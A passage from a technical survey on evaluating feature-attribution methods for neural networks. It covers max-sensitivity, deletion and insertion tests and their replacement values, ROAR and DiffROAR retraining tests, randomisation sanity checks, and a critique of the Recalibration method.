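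$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi) = \max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(F, y) - \Phi(F, x) \rVert .$$

A low value is good here, whereas a method should satisfy the axiom and score a high correlation on Sensitivity-n. In practice, researchers test random points $y$ within the radius $r$, so they may miss the largest change.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a collection of small test models, uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 100)$ to illustrate instability. As $x$ goes from 99.9 to 100.1, the output rises only from 0 to 0.1, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 1, so gradient times input jumps from 0 to 100.1. IG with a zero reference rises only from 0 to 0.1, because completeness makes the single input's attribution equal the output.

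A method can get a perfect stability score by ignoring the model. Yeh and colleagues point out that a map that is the same for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero. Dividing all attributions by ten also divides the max-sensitivity by ten, unless the test first puts the maps on a common scale. A large change in the map is correct if the model starts relying on different features.

Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend considering stability and infidelity together. Averaging maps over nearby inputs improved both in most of their experiments, so the two goals don't always conflict. But too much averaging moves the result towards the useless constant map.

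### The test has a reference of its own

Deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-n all need a value to replace each removed feature. Choosing this value poses the same problem as choosing a reference for IG, and the choice can determine which method scores best.

An example is the model $F = x_1 - 2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The input is (0.9, 0.1), so the first pixel is bright and the second is dark.

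| Replacement value | Replacing $x_1$ | Replacing $x_2$ | IG with the same reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Output falls by 0.9 | Output rises by 0.2 | (0.9, −0.2) |
| White | Output rises by 0.1 | Output falls by 1.8 | (−0.1, 1.8) |

IG with a black reference ranks features in the best possible order for a deletion test that replaces them with black, and in the worst possible order for one that replaces them with white. In any linear model, replacing feature $i$ with its reference value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is exactly the feature's IG attribution. Using the same value as the method's reference and the test's replacement therefore gives that method an advantage.

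Picard, Boissin and colleagues prove a similar result in *Back to the Baseline* (2024). For a linear model and a replacement value of zero, the best deletion rankings come from IG with a zero reference, gradient times input, occlusion and RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' own attribution method. Picard and colleagues claim that the gradient gives the best ranking if the test instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, but their proof has the sign reversed. The noise averages +1/2, so changing the features with the largest weights first raises the output fastest, which is the worst result on a deletion test. Their main point still holds, because the best ranking depends on $w_ix_i$ when the replacement is zero and only on $w_i$ when the test adds noise.

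They then tested whether this happens in deep networks. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, they scored 14,000 attribution maps with 11 replacement schemes, including black, the average colour of the dataset, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. They repeated the tests with nine schemes and 6,000 maps on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

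The ranking of methods by deletion score changed greatly with the replacement scheme on both networks. The ranking by insertion score was much more stable on ResNet50 and somewhat less so on the transformer. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, which makes that stability less reassuring. Most of the deletion score came from images close to the data. Closeness was measured by the distance from each image's internal representation to its nearest neighbour in the data. Picard and colleagues conclude that maps score well on insertion mainly by bringing the network back to familiar images in few steps.

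Stefan Blücher and colleagues proposed insertion minus deletion, under the name symmetric relevance gain, to get consistent rankings. Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement schemes and found it as unstable as insertion and deletion themselves. They attribute the earlier, better result to a narrower choice of schemes, which left out those that remove the most information. The finding applies equally to DiffID, which is also insertion minus deletion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still scores methods by this difference, though it warns that such scores can depend on the settings.

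A shared reference can be fair when it matches the comparison the user wants, because the score then measures how well the method answers that question. The score becomes misleading when a paper presents it as a measure of faithfulness in general.

### Unfamiliar images and the shape of the hole

A photograph with thousands of blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data. If the output drops, the cause could be either the loss of relevant information or the unfamiliarity of the altered image. Retraining the model on altered images is one way to address this problem, but it means testing a different model.

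The shape of the removed area can also carry information. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region on a plain canvas, which a classifier may label "balloon" whatever the region contains. If a map precisely covers a bird and the test paints those pixels grey, the bird's outline remains and the model may still recognise it. If it does, the map gets a poor deletion score because it was precise.

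Petsiuk and colleagues reduce the problem for insertion by starting from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges around the restored regions. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings.

In 2022, Yao Rong, Tobias Leemann and colleagues proposed ROAD, short for "remove and debias", which tries to hide the shape of the removed area. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting those beside, above and below it by 1/6 and the diagonal ones by 1/12. Some neighbours may be missing too, so the method solves for all the missing pixels together. It also adds a little noise.

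In a single row of pixels with values 2, $a$, $b$ and 8, where $a$ and $b$ are missing, plain averaging gives

$$a = \frac{2 + b}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{a + 8}{2},$$

so $a = 4$ and $b = 6$. The hole becomes a smooth ramp with no visible edge. Rong and colleagues found that rankings of methods then depended less on whether the test removed the most or the least important pixels first.

However, a smooth filling keeps some of the information that the test was supposed to remove, such as the general colour and brightness of the area. Among the schemes that Picard and colleagues tested, those that removed information more effectively also produced less familiar images.

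Filling the hole with a generative model can be worse. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the deletion test will remove the snow, and the generative model will probably restore it. Picard and colleagues show an example in which two very different masks produced nearly the same reconstructed picture, so they would get similar deletion scores.

Their own solution is to make a replacement image for each network. An optimiser adjusts an image until the activations in the last hidden layer are close to zero, while keeping the overall mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. For a given departure from the training data, this removed information better than the usual replacements did. But it also gives the test a very specific reference, so a version of IG that started from the same image could have an advantage for the same reason as in the linear example.

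### How weakly the metrics agree

If these metrics all measured faithfulness, they should broadly agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked this on a small image classifier with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They scored four attribution methods and an edge detector, using three metrics:

- the average fall in output when removing the most important pixels first, a version of deletion
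- the same average when removing the least important pixels first, where a small fall is good
- the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the change in output from removing it alone, which is similar to Sensitivity-1

The deletion score, computed by removing the most important pixels first, correlated with the single-pixel score at only 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Even two versions of the deletion score, one using the average colour to replace pixels and the other using random colours, correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

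Removing the least important pixels first reversed the ranking of the methods. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network, was among the best. It gives low scores to flat areas of colour, and painting those areas with the average colour removes little information. Gradient times input ranked last, although it had ranked first when the most important pixels were removed first and replaced with the average colour.

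Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The highest value was 0.48, below the 0.65 they take as a common threshold for reliability. An average score over a dataset is therefore a poor guide to which method explains a particular image best. Some of the variation could reflect real differences between images, since one method may work better on frogs and another on ships. The experiment covers one small network from 2019, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

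*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested four fidelity metrics, including infidelity, on a transparent model whose correct attributions are known. It concluded that these metrics aren't reliable enough for practical use.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that much of the disagreement does not come from measurement error. They prove that three popular criteria (infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency) can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the selected features are removed, and sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only those features are kept.

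In the four-feature model, for example, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.6 and removing $x_3$ lowers it by 0.4, so $x_1$ is better by comprehensiveness. Keeping only $x_1$ gives an output of 0 and keeping only $x_3$ gives 0.4, so $x_3$ is better by sufficiency. Both results are correct because a feature can be necessary without being sufficient.

Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a criterion according to what users will take the explanation to mean. This is good advice, but a difference in criteria doesn't explain all the disagreement. Their proof shows that reversals are possible but doesn't show how common they are, and changing the replacement colour in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment altered the scores even though the question stayed the same.

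### Controlling how much a language model sees

In tests of language models, removing whole words can also produce unnatural text, so two metrics, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, mask words at random. Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and measures how well the model keeps its original prediction. Soft-NC removes each word with that same probability and measures how much the prediction changes.

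Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher average attribution scores keeps more words under Soft-NS. On film reviews, IG kept an average of 18 words and random scores kept 80. The random scores ranked second of eight methods on Soft-NS, behind Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62.

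Their remedy is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that the expected share of words kept equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

For example, four words with scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.29. To keep 45% of them on average, the test uses $\alpha = 1/2$, which changes the scores to 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 without changing their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random maskings each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

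With this control, random scores had the lowest average on the Soft-NS test for both language models, Llama and Mistral. They remained competitive on the Soft-NC test, where they beat three of the eight other methods on Llama. Huang and Chan also found that attribution methods had an advantage over random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Either the models need a lot of context to make any sensible prediction, or the methods rank the most important words badly, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

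Equalising the number of words removes one unfair advantage, but two maps with the same ranking can still get different scores if one has more evenly spread values. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their own method, which had the best Soft-NC average, produces spread-out values that suit these metrics. The test still removes a word by setting its embedding to zero, which corresponds to no word in the vocabulary.

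## Tests that retrain or randomise the model

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy drop in a deletion test can occur because the altered images are unfamiliar to the model. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet50 fell from 77% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 64%, so most of the drop had not come from lost information.

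### ROAR and DiffROAR

Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), gives the network a chance to get used to the damage:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat with other fractions and random seeds.

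Low accuracy is good because it means the ranking found the informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues compare each method with a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network. ROAR gives each method one score for the whole dataset, so it can't show whether the map for a particular image is right.

A test of the idea used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The worst possible ranking removes the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly under this ranking, which made it look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the useless features, 75% of the total, were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

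Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, wanted to know whether highly ranked pixels are more informative than low-ranked ones, which ROAR doesn't test directly. Their metric, DiffROAR, trains one network on images that keep only the top fraction $k$ of the pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom fraction $k$:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k \text{ kept}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k \text{ kept}).$$

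A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the ranking is the wrong way round. The second term is the ROAR accuracy after removing all but the bottom $k$, so DiffROAR adds a keep-and-retrain test to ROAR.

### What retraining costs

A study needs one training run for each combination of method, removal fraction and seed. With six methods, five fractions and ten seeds, that is $6 \times 5 \times 10 = 300$ runs. DiffROAR would need 600 for the same setup because it trains on the top and bottom pixels separately. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks.

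Few groups have enough compute to retrain models repeatedly on ImageNet. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used CIFAR-10 because it needed 120 runs to cover eight methods, five fractions and three repeats. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also used CIFAR-10. That dataset has 60,000 images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so results on it are weak evidence of how methods behave on large photographs.

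The maps also take a lot of compute, since the test needs one for every training image. An epoch (one pass through the training data) takes one gradient evaluation per image, so IG with 50 steps takes about as much compute as 50 epochs, which can be a whole training run. A method with 100 references and 50 steps from each would take as much as 5,000 epochs, or 100 training runs of that length.

Researchers therefore have a strong reason to limit the computation used for each attribution. Hooker and colleagues ran IG with 25 steps, which leaves large numerical errors on the ImageNet classifier that Swain and Singhi tested. Such errors may partly explain why IG did no better than random rankings in Hooker and colleagues' study.

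### Information in the data or reliance by the model

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) objects that retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

This matters when features are redundant. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a model that uses only $x_1$, although a retrained model could do equally well with $x_2$. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both copies of a yes-or-no label and $x_3$ is noise. The correct attributions give everything to $x_1$ and zero to the other two, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ tie and can be ranked in either order. The table shows the accuracy of retrained networks; guessing gives 50%.

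| Ranking | Top one removed | Top two removed | Only top one kept | DiffROAR, one feature kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ (correct) | 100% | 50% | 100% | +50 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ (correct) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ (wrong) | 100% | 50% | 100% | +50 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ (wrong) | 100% | 100% | 50% | −50 |

ROAR can't distinguish the second ranking, which is correct, from the last one, which puts noise first. DiffROAR can, but it also gives a good score to the ranking that starts with $x_2$, a feature the model doesn't use. A plain deletion test would get this case right, because the original model's output changes only when $x_1$ is removed.

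Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't, they say, the pixels were either useless to the model or redundant, and removing several different fractions of the pixels should reveal redundancy as a sudden drop at a larger fraction. But in the table, the later drop shows only that the data contain duplicates, not which one the model used. Hooker and colleagues also advise masking any inputs that the model is known to ignore before retraining. That would fix the example, but in a deep network, finding those inputs is what the attribution method is for.

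A drop in accuracy can mislead as well. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) constructs a case with two independent coin flips, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where the label equals $x_1$. If a badly trained model relies on $x_2$, a faithful map ranks $x_2$ first. Removing $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ in the data, so the retrained network scores 100%. A map that always ranks $x_1$ first, regardless of what the model uses, lowers accuracy to 50%, so the test rates it above the faithful map.

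Few people would want to explain a model that bad, but milder mismatches are likely. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that training does not guarantee that a network uses every relevant feature in proportion to its true importance. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding where a dataset's information lies than to checking what one network relies on.

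### Signs, smoothness and the shape of the mask

Cai and colleagues trace another distortion to negative attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first, so it leaves those with large negative values in place, and these can be highly informative.

Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of each class, and water appears in 90 duck photographs, 30 frog photographs and no others. Water counts towards "duck", so it gets negative attributions in the frog photographs. ROAR then erases the water from the duck photographs but leaves it in the frog photographs. The share of photographs with water that show a frog rises from 25% to 100%, and the retrained network can learn to identify frogs by the water.

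The obvious remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their attributions. Hooker and colleagues had already found that squaring the attributions, which gives the same ranking, moved IG and plain gradients from below the random ranking to slightly above it. This fits Cai and colleagues' explanation well. It also means that an early ROAR result for signed IG maps is weak evidence of how well IG finds relevant pixels.

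Song and colleagues found that smooth attribution maps have an advantage. They blurred maps with a Gaussian filter, which adds no information about the model. Blurring improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, although some of the differences were small. It also improved the mean score in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, the variant that fills in removed pixels smoothly.

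Their argument calls for caution because blurring can improve a ranking by removing noise, without adding information. Their experiment with random masks is harder to dismiss. In photographs of birds, they removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area.

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
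| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neither mask depends on a model, yet the rectangle gets a far better ROAR score. A network can use neighbouring pixels to fill in scattered gaps, but it can't fill in a missing bird that way. Averaging over references or paths tends to make maps smoother, so it could improve a ROAR score in the same way without making the attributions more faithful. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring values differ, alongside the scores.

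The shape of the mask can also reveal the label, because a retrained network can learn to recognise a bird-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD, which was designed to reduce this leak.

### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

Cai and colleagues propose a test that changes the explained model less than full retraining does. It keeps the top-ranked pixels, freezes the network's hidden layers, and retrains only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the epochs, this takes about a hundredth of the compute of full retraining.

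In the example with duplicates, suppose the hidden layers carry $x_1$ but ignore $x_2$. The final layer can still reach 100% accuracy if the test keeps only $x_1$, but accuracy stays at 50% if it keeps only $x_2$, because the hidden layers pass nothing on. The ranking that ROAR and DiffROAR accepted now fails the test. However, the test loses part of the benefit of retraining, because the frozen layers can still respond poorly to unfamiliar images.

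Hooker and colleagues had kept the top pixels and fully retrained the model, but all the methods scored within a narrow range. Cai and colleagues get clearer differences. They argue that their test works because it ranks IG above SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad above the plain gradient, as they expect from theory. Using the test to show that IG is good would then be close to circular. IG's reference was also the test's replacement value, which favours IG for the reason given under deletion tests.

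Testing on data where the relevant features are known avoids some of these problems. Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, in which each image has a handwritten digit in one randomly chosen half and an uninformative pattern in the other. Only the digit determines the label, so a faithful map of an accurate model should highlight it. Plain gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves. Such tests can reveal clear failures, but a method that passes them may still fail on photographs.

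### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) propose two checks for a much weaker requirement than faithfulness. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed.

The random-weights check replaces the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compares the new map with the original after each layer. The random-labels check shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

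Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU unit during the backward pass, failed the random-weights check because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. An edge detector would fail in the same way. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that fails is no use for debugging a model. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights or labels, not that it depends on them correctly.

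The result for IG depended on whether the comparison used absolute or signed values. With absolute values, the rank correlation with the original map stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers were randomised. With signed values, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

A linear model shows how this happens. Take an input of (0, 0, 1, 1), a zero reference and trained weights that give attributions of (0, 0, 0.8, −0.5). Random weights might give (0, 0, −0.6, 0.7). The rank correlation between the two maps is −1 with signs but 0.78 with absolute values, because the two black pixels match the reference and get zero under any weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirms that multiplying by the input carries the input's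 structure into the map, and finds that conclusions from images don't transfer directly to text.

In *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier paper by Adebayo and colleagues, IG co-inventors Sundararajan and Taly blame the absolute values. They add that scaling each map to a fixed range also hides that the sum of the attributions approaches zero as the weights become random. We think they are right about IG, but the warning still applies to the many users who look at absolute values. Tests still use them too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports absolute rank correlations.

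Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can also make a method fail the check. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so trained and untrained networks may both respond to it, and their maps could be similar yet both correct. They trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and the Guided Backpropagation maps of the trained and untrained networks then differed clearly. If both this method and plain gradients can pass, the check may be too weak to separate methods that people use.

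Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking attribution methods by how much their maps change when the model is randomised. Noise scores extremely well on such a ranking because two independent noise maps have nothing in common. A faithful map should sometimes stay similar. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the patch remains irrelevant however the layers above are randomised. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer may barely affect the output.

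In experiments by Binder and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation did worse than IG on the random-weights check but clearly better on a deletion test that replaced patches with blurred ones. They therefore accept the check only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map at all. Averaging attributions removes noise, which could make a method look worse if the check were used to rank methods.

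*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) tries to fix the random-weights check in two ways. One version averages over samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes once all the weights are random, instead of comparing the maps directly.

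## Recalibration: choosing valid points for each feature

Several of the test results above changed when researchers replaced signed attributions with their absolute values. Yang and colleagues, who developed Local Path Integration, think absolute values are needed because the references are badly chosen. To fix this, they published Recalibration in 2023, an add-on for methods that average over several references. It computes the same gradients as the original method, then decides separately for each pixel which of them to use. They describe this as integrating along a non-linear path, so it would combine several references with a curved path.

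### The complaint about absolute values

Attributions often switch between positive and negative from one pixel to the next, even within a plain patch of sky, so users take absolute values to get a readable map. Yang and colleagues object that this changes the order of the pixels, although a higher score is supposed to mean a more relevant pixel. Taking absolute values also gives up the axioms, which apply to signed scores. For example, attributions of 3, −5 and 1 for three features sum to the output difference, −1. Their absolute values sum to 9, and the feature that lowered the output most moves from last place to first.

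They are right about the axioms, but the choice between absolute and signed values depends on what "relevant" means. Absolute values show which features affect the output in either direction, including one with an attribution of −5, while signed values show which features support the predicted class.

The complaint is more convincing where the signs are mostly noise. If the pixels in a patch of sky get scores of +0.3 or −0.3 at random, the signed scores cancel over the patch, while absolute values make the whole patch look important.

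### What makes a point valid

Recalibration starts from a "desired reference", which represents a feature's absence and is defined by the model's output rather than by a colour. It is the point that would be reached by changing the feature in the direction that lowers the class score until the score stops falling. In *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023), Akhtar, a member of the same group, and Jalwana also define a feature's absence by its position relative to a local minimum of the model's output.

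A point $\tilde x$ is valid for feature $i$ if it lies between the input and that feature's desired reference. The method doesn't compute the desired reference but applies a test to each point:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x)\,(x_i - \tilde x_i) \ge 0 .$$

For $F(x) = x^2$ with input 1, the output falls until $x = 0$, so the desired reference is 0.

| Point | Gradient | Input minus point | Product | Position |
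|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | Beyond the desired reference |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Between the desired reference and the input |
| 1.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | On the other side of the input |

The test picks out the right points here because there is one feature and one valley. With several valleys, it would also accept points far beyond the nearest valley, wherever the slope has the right sign.

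With several features, whether a point is valid for one feature also depends on the values of the others. For $x_1x_2$ at (1,1), the point (0.5, 0.5) is valid for $x_1$, because the gradient and the remaining distance are both 0.5. The point (0.5, −0.5) has the same value of $x_1$ but isn't valid, because the gradient is −0.5. So $x_1$ has no fixed range of valid values.

The product in the test is the credit the feature would get from the point, so a point counts as valid when that credit isn't negative.

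### Filtering single points

The basic algorithm takes the references from an existing method, such as IG-Uniform, and draws straight lines from them to the input. For each feature, it then does the following:

1. Compute the gradient at every point on every line.
2. Multiply it by the distance from the point to the input.
3. Discard the negative products.
4. Average the remaining products and multiply the result by a constant $\lambda$.

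One gradient evaluation gives the gradient for every feature at a point, but the method selects valid points separately for each feature. An image on the line can therefore be valid for one pixel and invalid for its neighbour.

Suppose five points give a pixel the products 0.4, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. Their average is 0.06. Recalibration keeps only 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.23. A second pixel with a product of 0.1 at every point averages 0.1 with or without recalibration, so it ranks above the first pixel before recalibration and below it afterwards. The constant $\lambda$ is the same for all pixels, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

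The algorithm divides by the number of products it keeps, not by the total number of points. In this example, dividing by all five would give 0.14, which is still above 0.1. The choice of divisor matters more when the algorithm keeps few products. A pixel with one product of 0.5 and four of −0.5 has a plain average of −0.3, but recalibration gives it 0.5. One favourable point is therefore enough to rank a pixel highly even if it mostly lowers the output. The algorithm has no rule for a pixel with no valid points, although zero would be the natural score.

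The constant $\lambda$ is needed because each product uses the distance from the input to the point, and not the whole distance to the reference. Yang and colleagues prove that the average distance to many evenly spaced points is half the distance to the reference, so they set $\lambda = 2$. But the proof covers only the distances, while the method multiplies each distance by a different gradient. On a straight line, $x_i - \tilde x_i = (1-\alpha)(x_i - x_i')$. If every point passes the test, the score from one reference is therefore

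$$(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 2(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

Gradients near the reference count almost double, and gradients near the input hardly count. This is the opposite of path-sampled IG, whose uniform version favours gradients near the input. For $F(x) = x^2$ with reference 0 and input 1, the score is 2/3 although the output rises by 1, so completeness fails even when the filter removes nothing. The weighting could also improve some maps by itself, because a classifier's output tends to rise early on the line from a black image, where the weights are largest.

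### Filtering whole references

A second algorithm applies the test to complete references:

1. Average the gradient over all the points on the line from a reference.
2. Multiply the average by the feature's distance from the reference to the input, which gives the ordinary IG attribution for that reference.
3. Discard this attribution for the feature if it is negative.
4. Average the remaining attributions over the references.

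(The printed pseudocode sets the running gradient to zero only once, before it loops over the references, but the accompanying text makes clear that each reference has its own average.)

Positive and negative credits from the same line can now cancel before the filtering step. If two references give a pixel attributions of 0.5 and −0.3, the plain average is 0.1 and the recalibrated score is 0.5. Expected Gradients takes one point per reference. In that case both algorithms keep the same points, because $x_i - \tilde x_i$ and $x_i - x_i'$ always have the same sign, but they weight those points differently.

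Yang and colleagues justify this version by importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an integral from few samples. It draws more samples where they are most useful and corrects for the uneven sampling:

$$\int f(X)\,dX \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x^{(i)})}{g(x^{(i)})},$$

where $g$ is the density from which the samples come. They show that a plain average is enough if $g$ is nearly uniform. They then argue that the integral from a desired reference to the input should be positive, so the method can average only the positive integrals.

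In that last step, recalibration discards samples because of their results and makes no correction, so it isn't importance sampling. Importance sampling divides by the density $g$, which keeps the estimate centred on the true integral however unevenly the samples fall. If half the references give a feature +1 and half give −1, the true average is 0, and importance sampling would approach 0 with any suitable density. The filtered average is 1 however many references are used.

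### The experiments

Yang and colleagues gave every method the same budget. On ImageNet, each had 50 gradient evaluations per image:

| Method | References | Points per reference |
|---|---|---|
| IG-Uniform, IG-SG, IG-SQ | 10 | 5 |
| Expected Gradients | 50 | 1 |
| AGI | 5 | 10 |
| IG | 1 | 50 |

SmoothGrad also used 50 evaluations. On the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the methods with several references each used 30. Recalibration reuses gradients that the original method has already computed, so any gain over the original can't come from extra gradient evaluations.

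The tests covered local and global metrics:

| Metric | Images | Network |
|---|---|---|
| DiffID | ImageNet | VGG-16, ResNet-34 |
| Sensitivity-n | ImageNet | VGG-16, ResNet-34 |
| Sensitivity-n | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 |
| DiffROAR | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 |

On DiffID, recalibration improved all five methods that use several references. Yang and colleagues describe the gains as strong for IG-Uniform, IG-SG and AGI, and reasonably large for Expected Gradients and IG-SQ. The recalibrated methods also beat plain gradients, IG, SmoothGrad and FullGrad, which adds the gradients of the network's bias terms.

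Noise in the original maps could explain part of this pattern. By the variance formula in the section on sampling, ten references with five points each give a noisier average than 50 references with one point each. IG-Uniform and IG-SG used the noisier split and gained more than Expected Gradients, but IG-SQ also used it and gained less.

The paper also gives scores for the maps of one example photograph. They range from 3.7 to 10.8 for signed maps, from 4.3 to 11.3 for absolute values and from 13.0 to 33.1 after recalibration. According to the caption, lower values are better, which would make recalibration the worst of the three, but the text describes the higher values as improvements. Because the scores cover only one photograph and the paper contradicts itself on how to read them, they can't show whether recalibration helps or hurts.

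On DiffROAR, recalibration generally helped all five methods. The usual protocol trains each network from random weights, but Yang and colleagues trained a network once and then fine-tuned it for ten epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.01. A fine-tuned network may retain what it learned from the original images, so the results aren't directly comparable with other DiffROAR scores. One caption labels some of the DiffROAR curves as ImageNet results, although the text describes retraining only on the two CIFAR datasets.

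The Sensitivity-n test followed Ancona and colleagues' procedure, using sets of 10% to 90% of the pixels. Recalibrated maps generally had higher correlations than the signed originals, though on CIFAR the improvement came mainly with smaller sets. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the maps aligning better with the foreground object. That is plausible, but it means a map can do well by locating the object even if it gets the sign of individual contributions wrong. Correlation also ignores scale, so the test wouldn't detect that recalibration inflates the scores.

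#### Points or whole references

A separate experiment compared the two filters, using IG-Uniform on 1,000 ImageNet images with five points per reference. On ResNet-34, filtering whole references worked well with a few references, but filtering points needed many. On VGG-16, filtering whole references did no better than filtering points. Both filters improved as the number of references grew.

Yang and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 has a more complicated output surface, which a straight line captures poorly, and that the skip connections in ResNet-34 make its surface flatter. Two networks are too few to establish this, since they differ in many other ways. The filters discard different things, and the point version also gives extra weight to gradients near the reference. Using the same weights in both filters would show whether the weighting matters.

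#### Training and sanity checks

Recalibrated attributions can also be used in a training penalty, as Expected Gradients was originally. Yang and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and penalised differences between neighbouring pixels' attributions. They computed the attributions using five references and one point for each. The networks trained with recalibrated scores were more accurate on images with added Gaussian noise than those trained with ordinary Expected Gradients.

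We can't conclude much from this result about whether the scores are faithful. Large positive and negative credits can cancel in an ordinary average and so avoid the penalty, but they can't cancel after filtering. The penalty therefore probably pushes harder towards small gradients, which make a network less sensitive to noise.

The random-labels check compares maps from networks trained on true and shuffled labels, and recalibrated maps differed more between the two than the original maps did. (According to the caption, larger correlations are better, but the check requires the maps to differ.) Judging by example images, recalibrated maps also changed more as the layers of an Inception V3 network were randomised. Recalibration therefore depends on what the network has learned. But a larger change isn't evidence of a better map, because pure noise does extremely well when methods are ranked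 this way, as Binder and colleagues pointed out.

### What happens to evidence against a class

Every score that recalibration produces is zero or positive. A feature that always lowers the output has no valid points, so it does not appear in the map. If a feature lowers the output on average but not at every point, its score can become positive.

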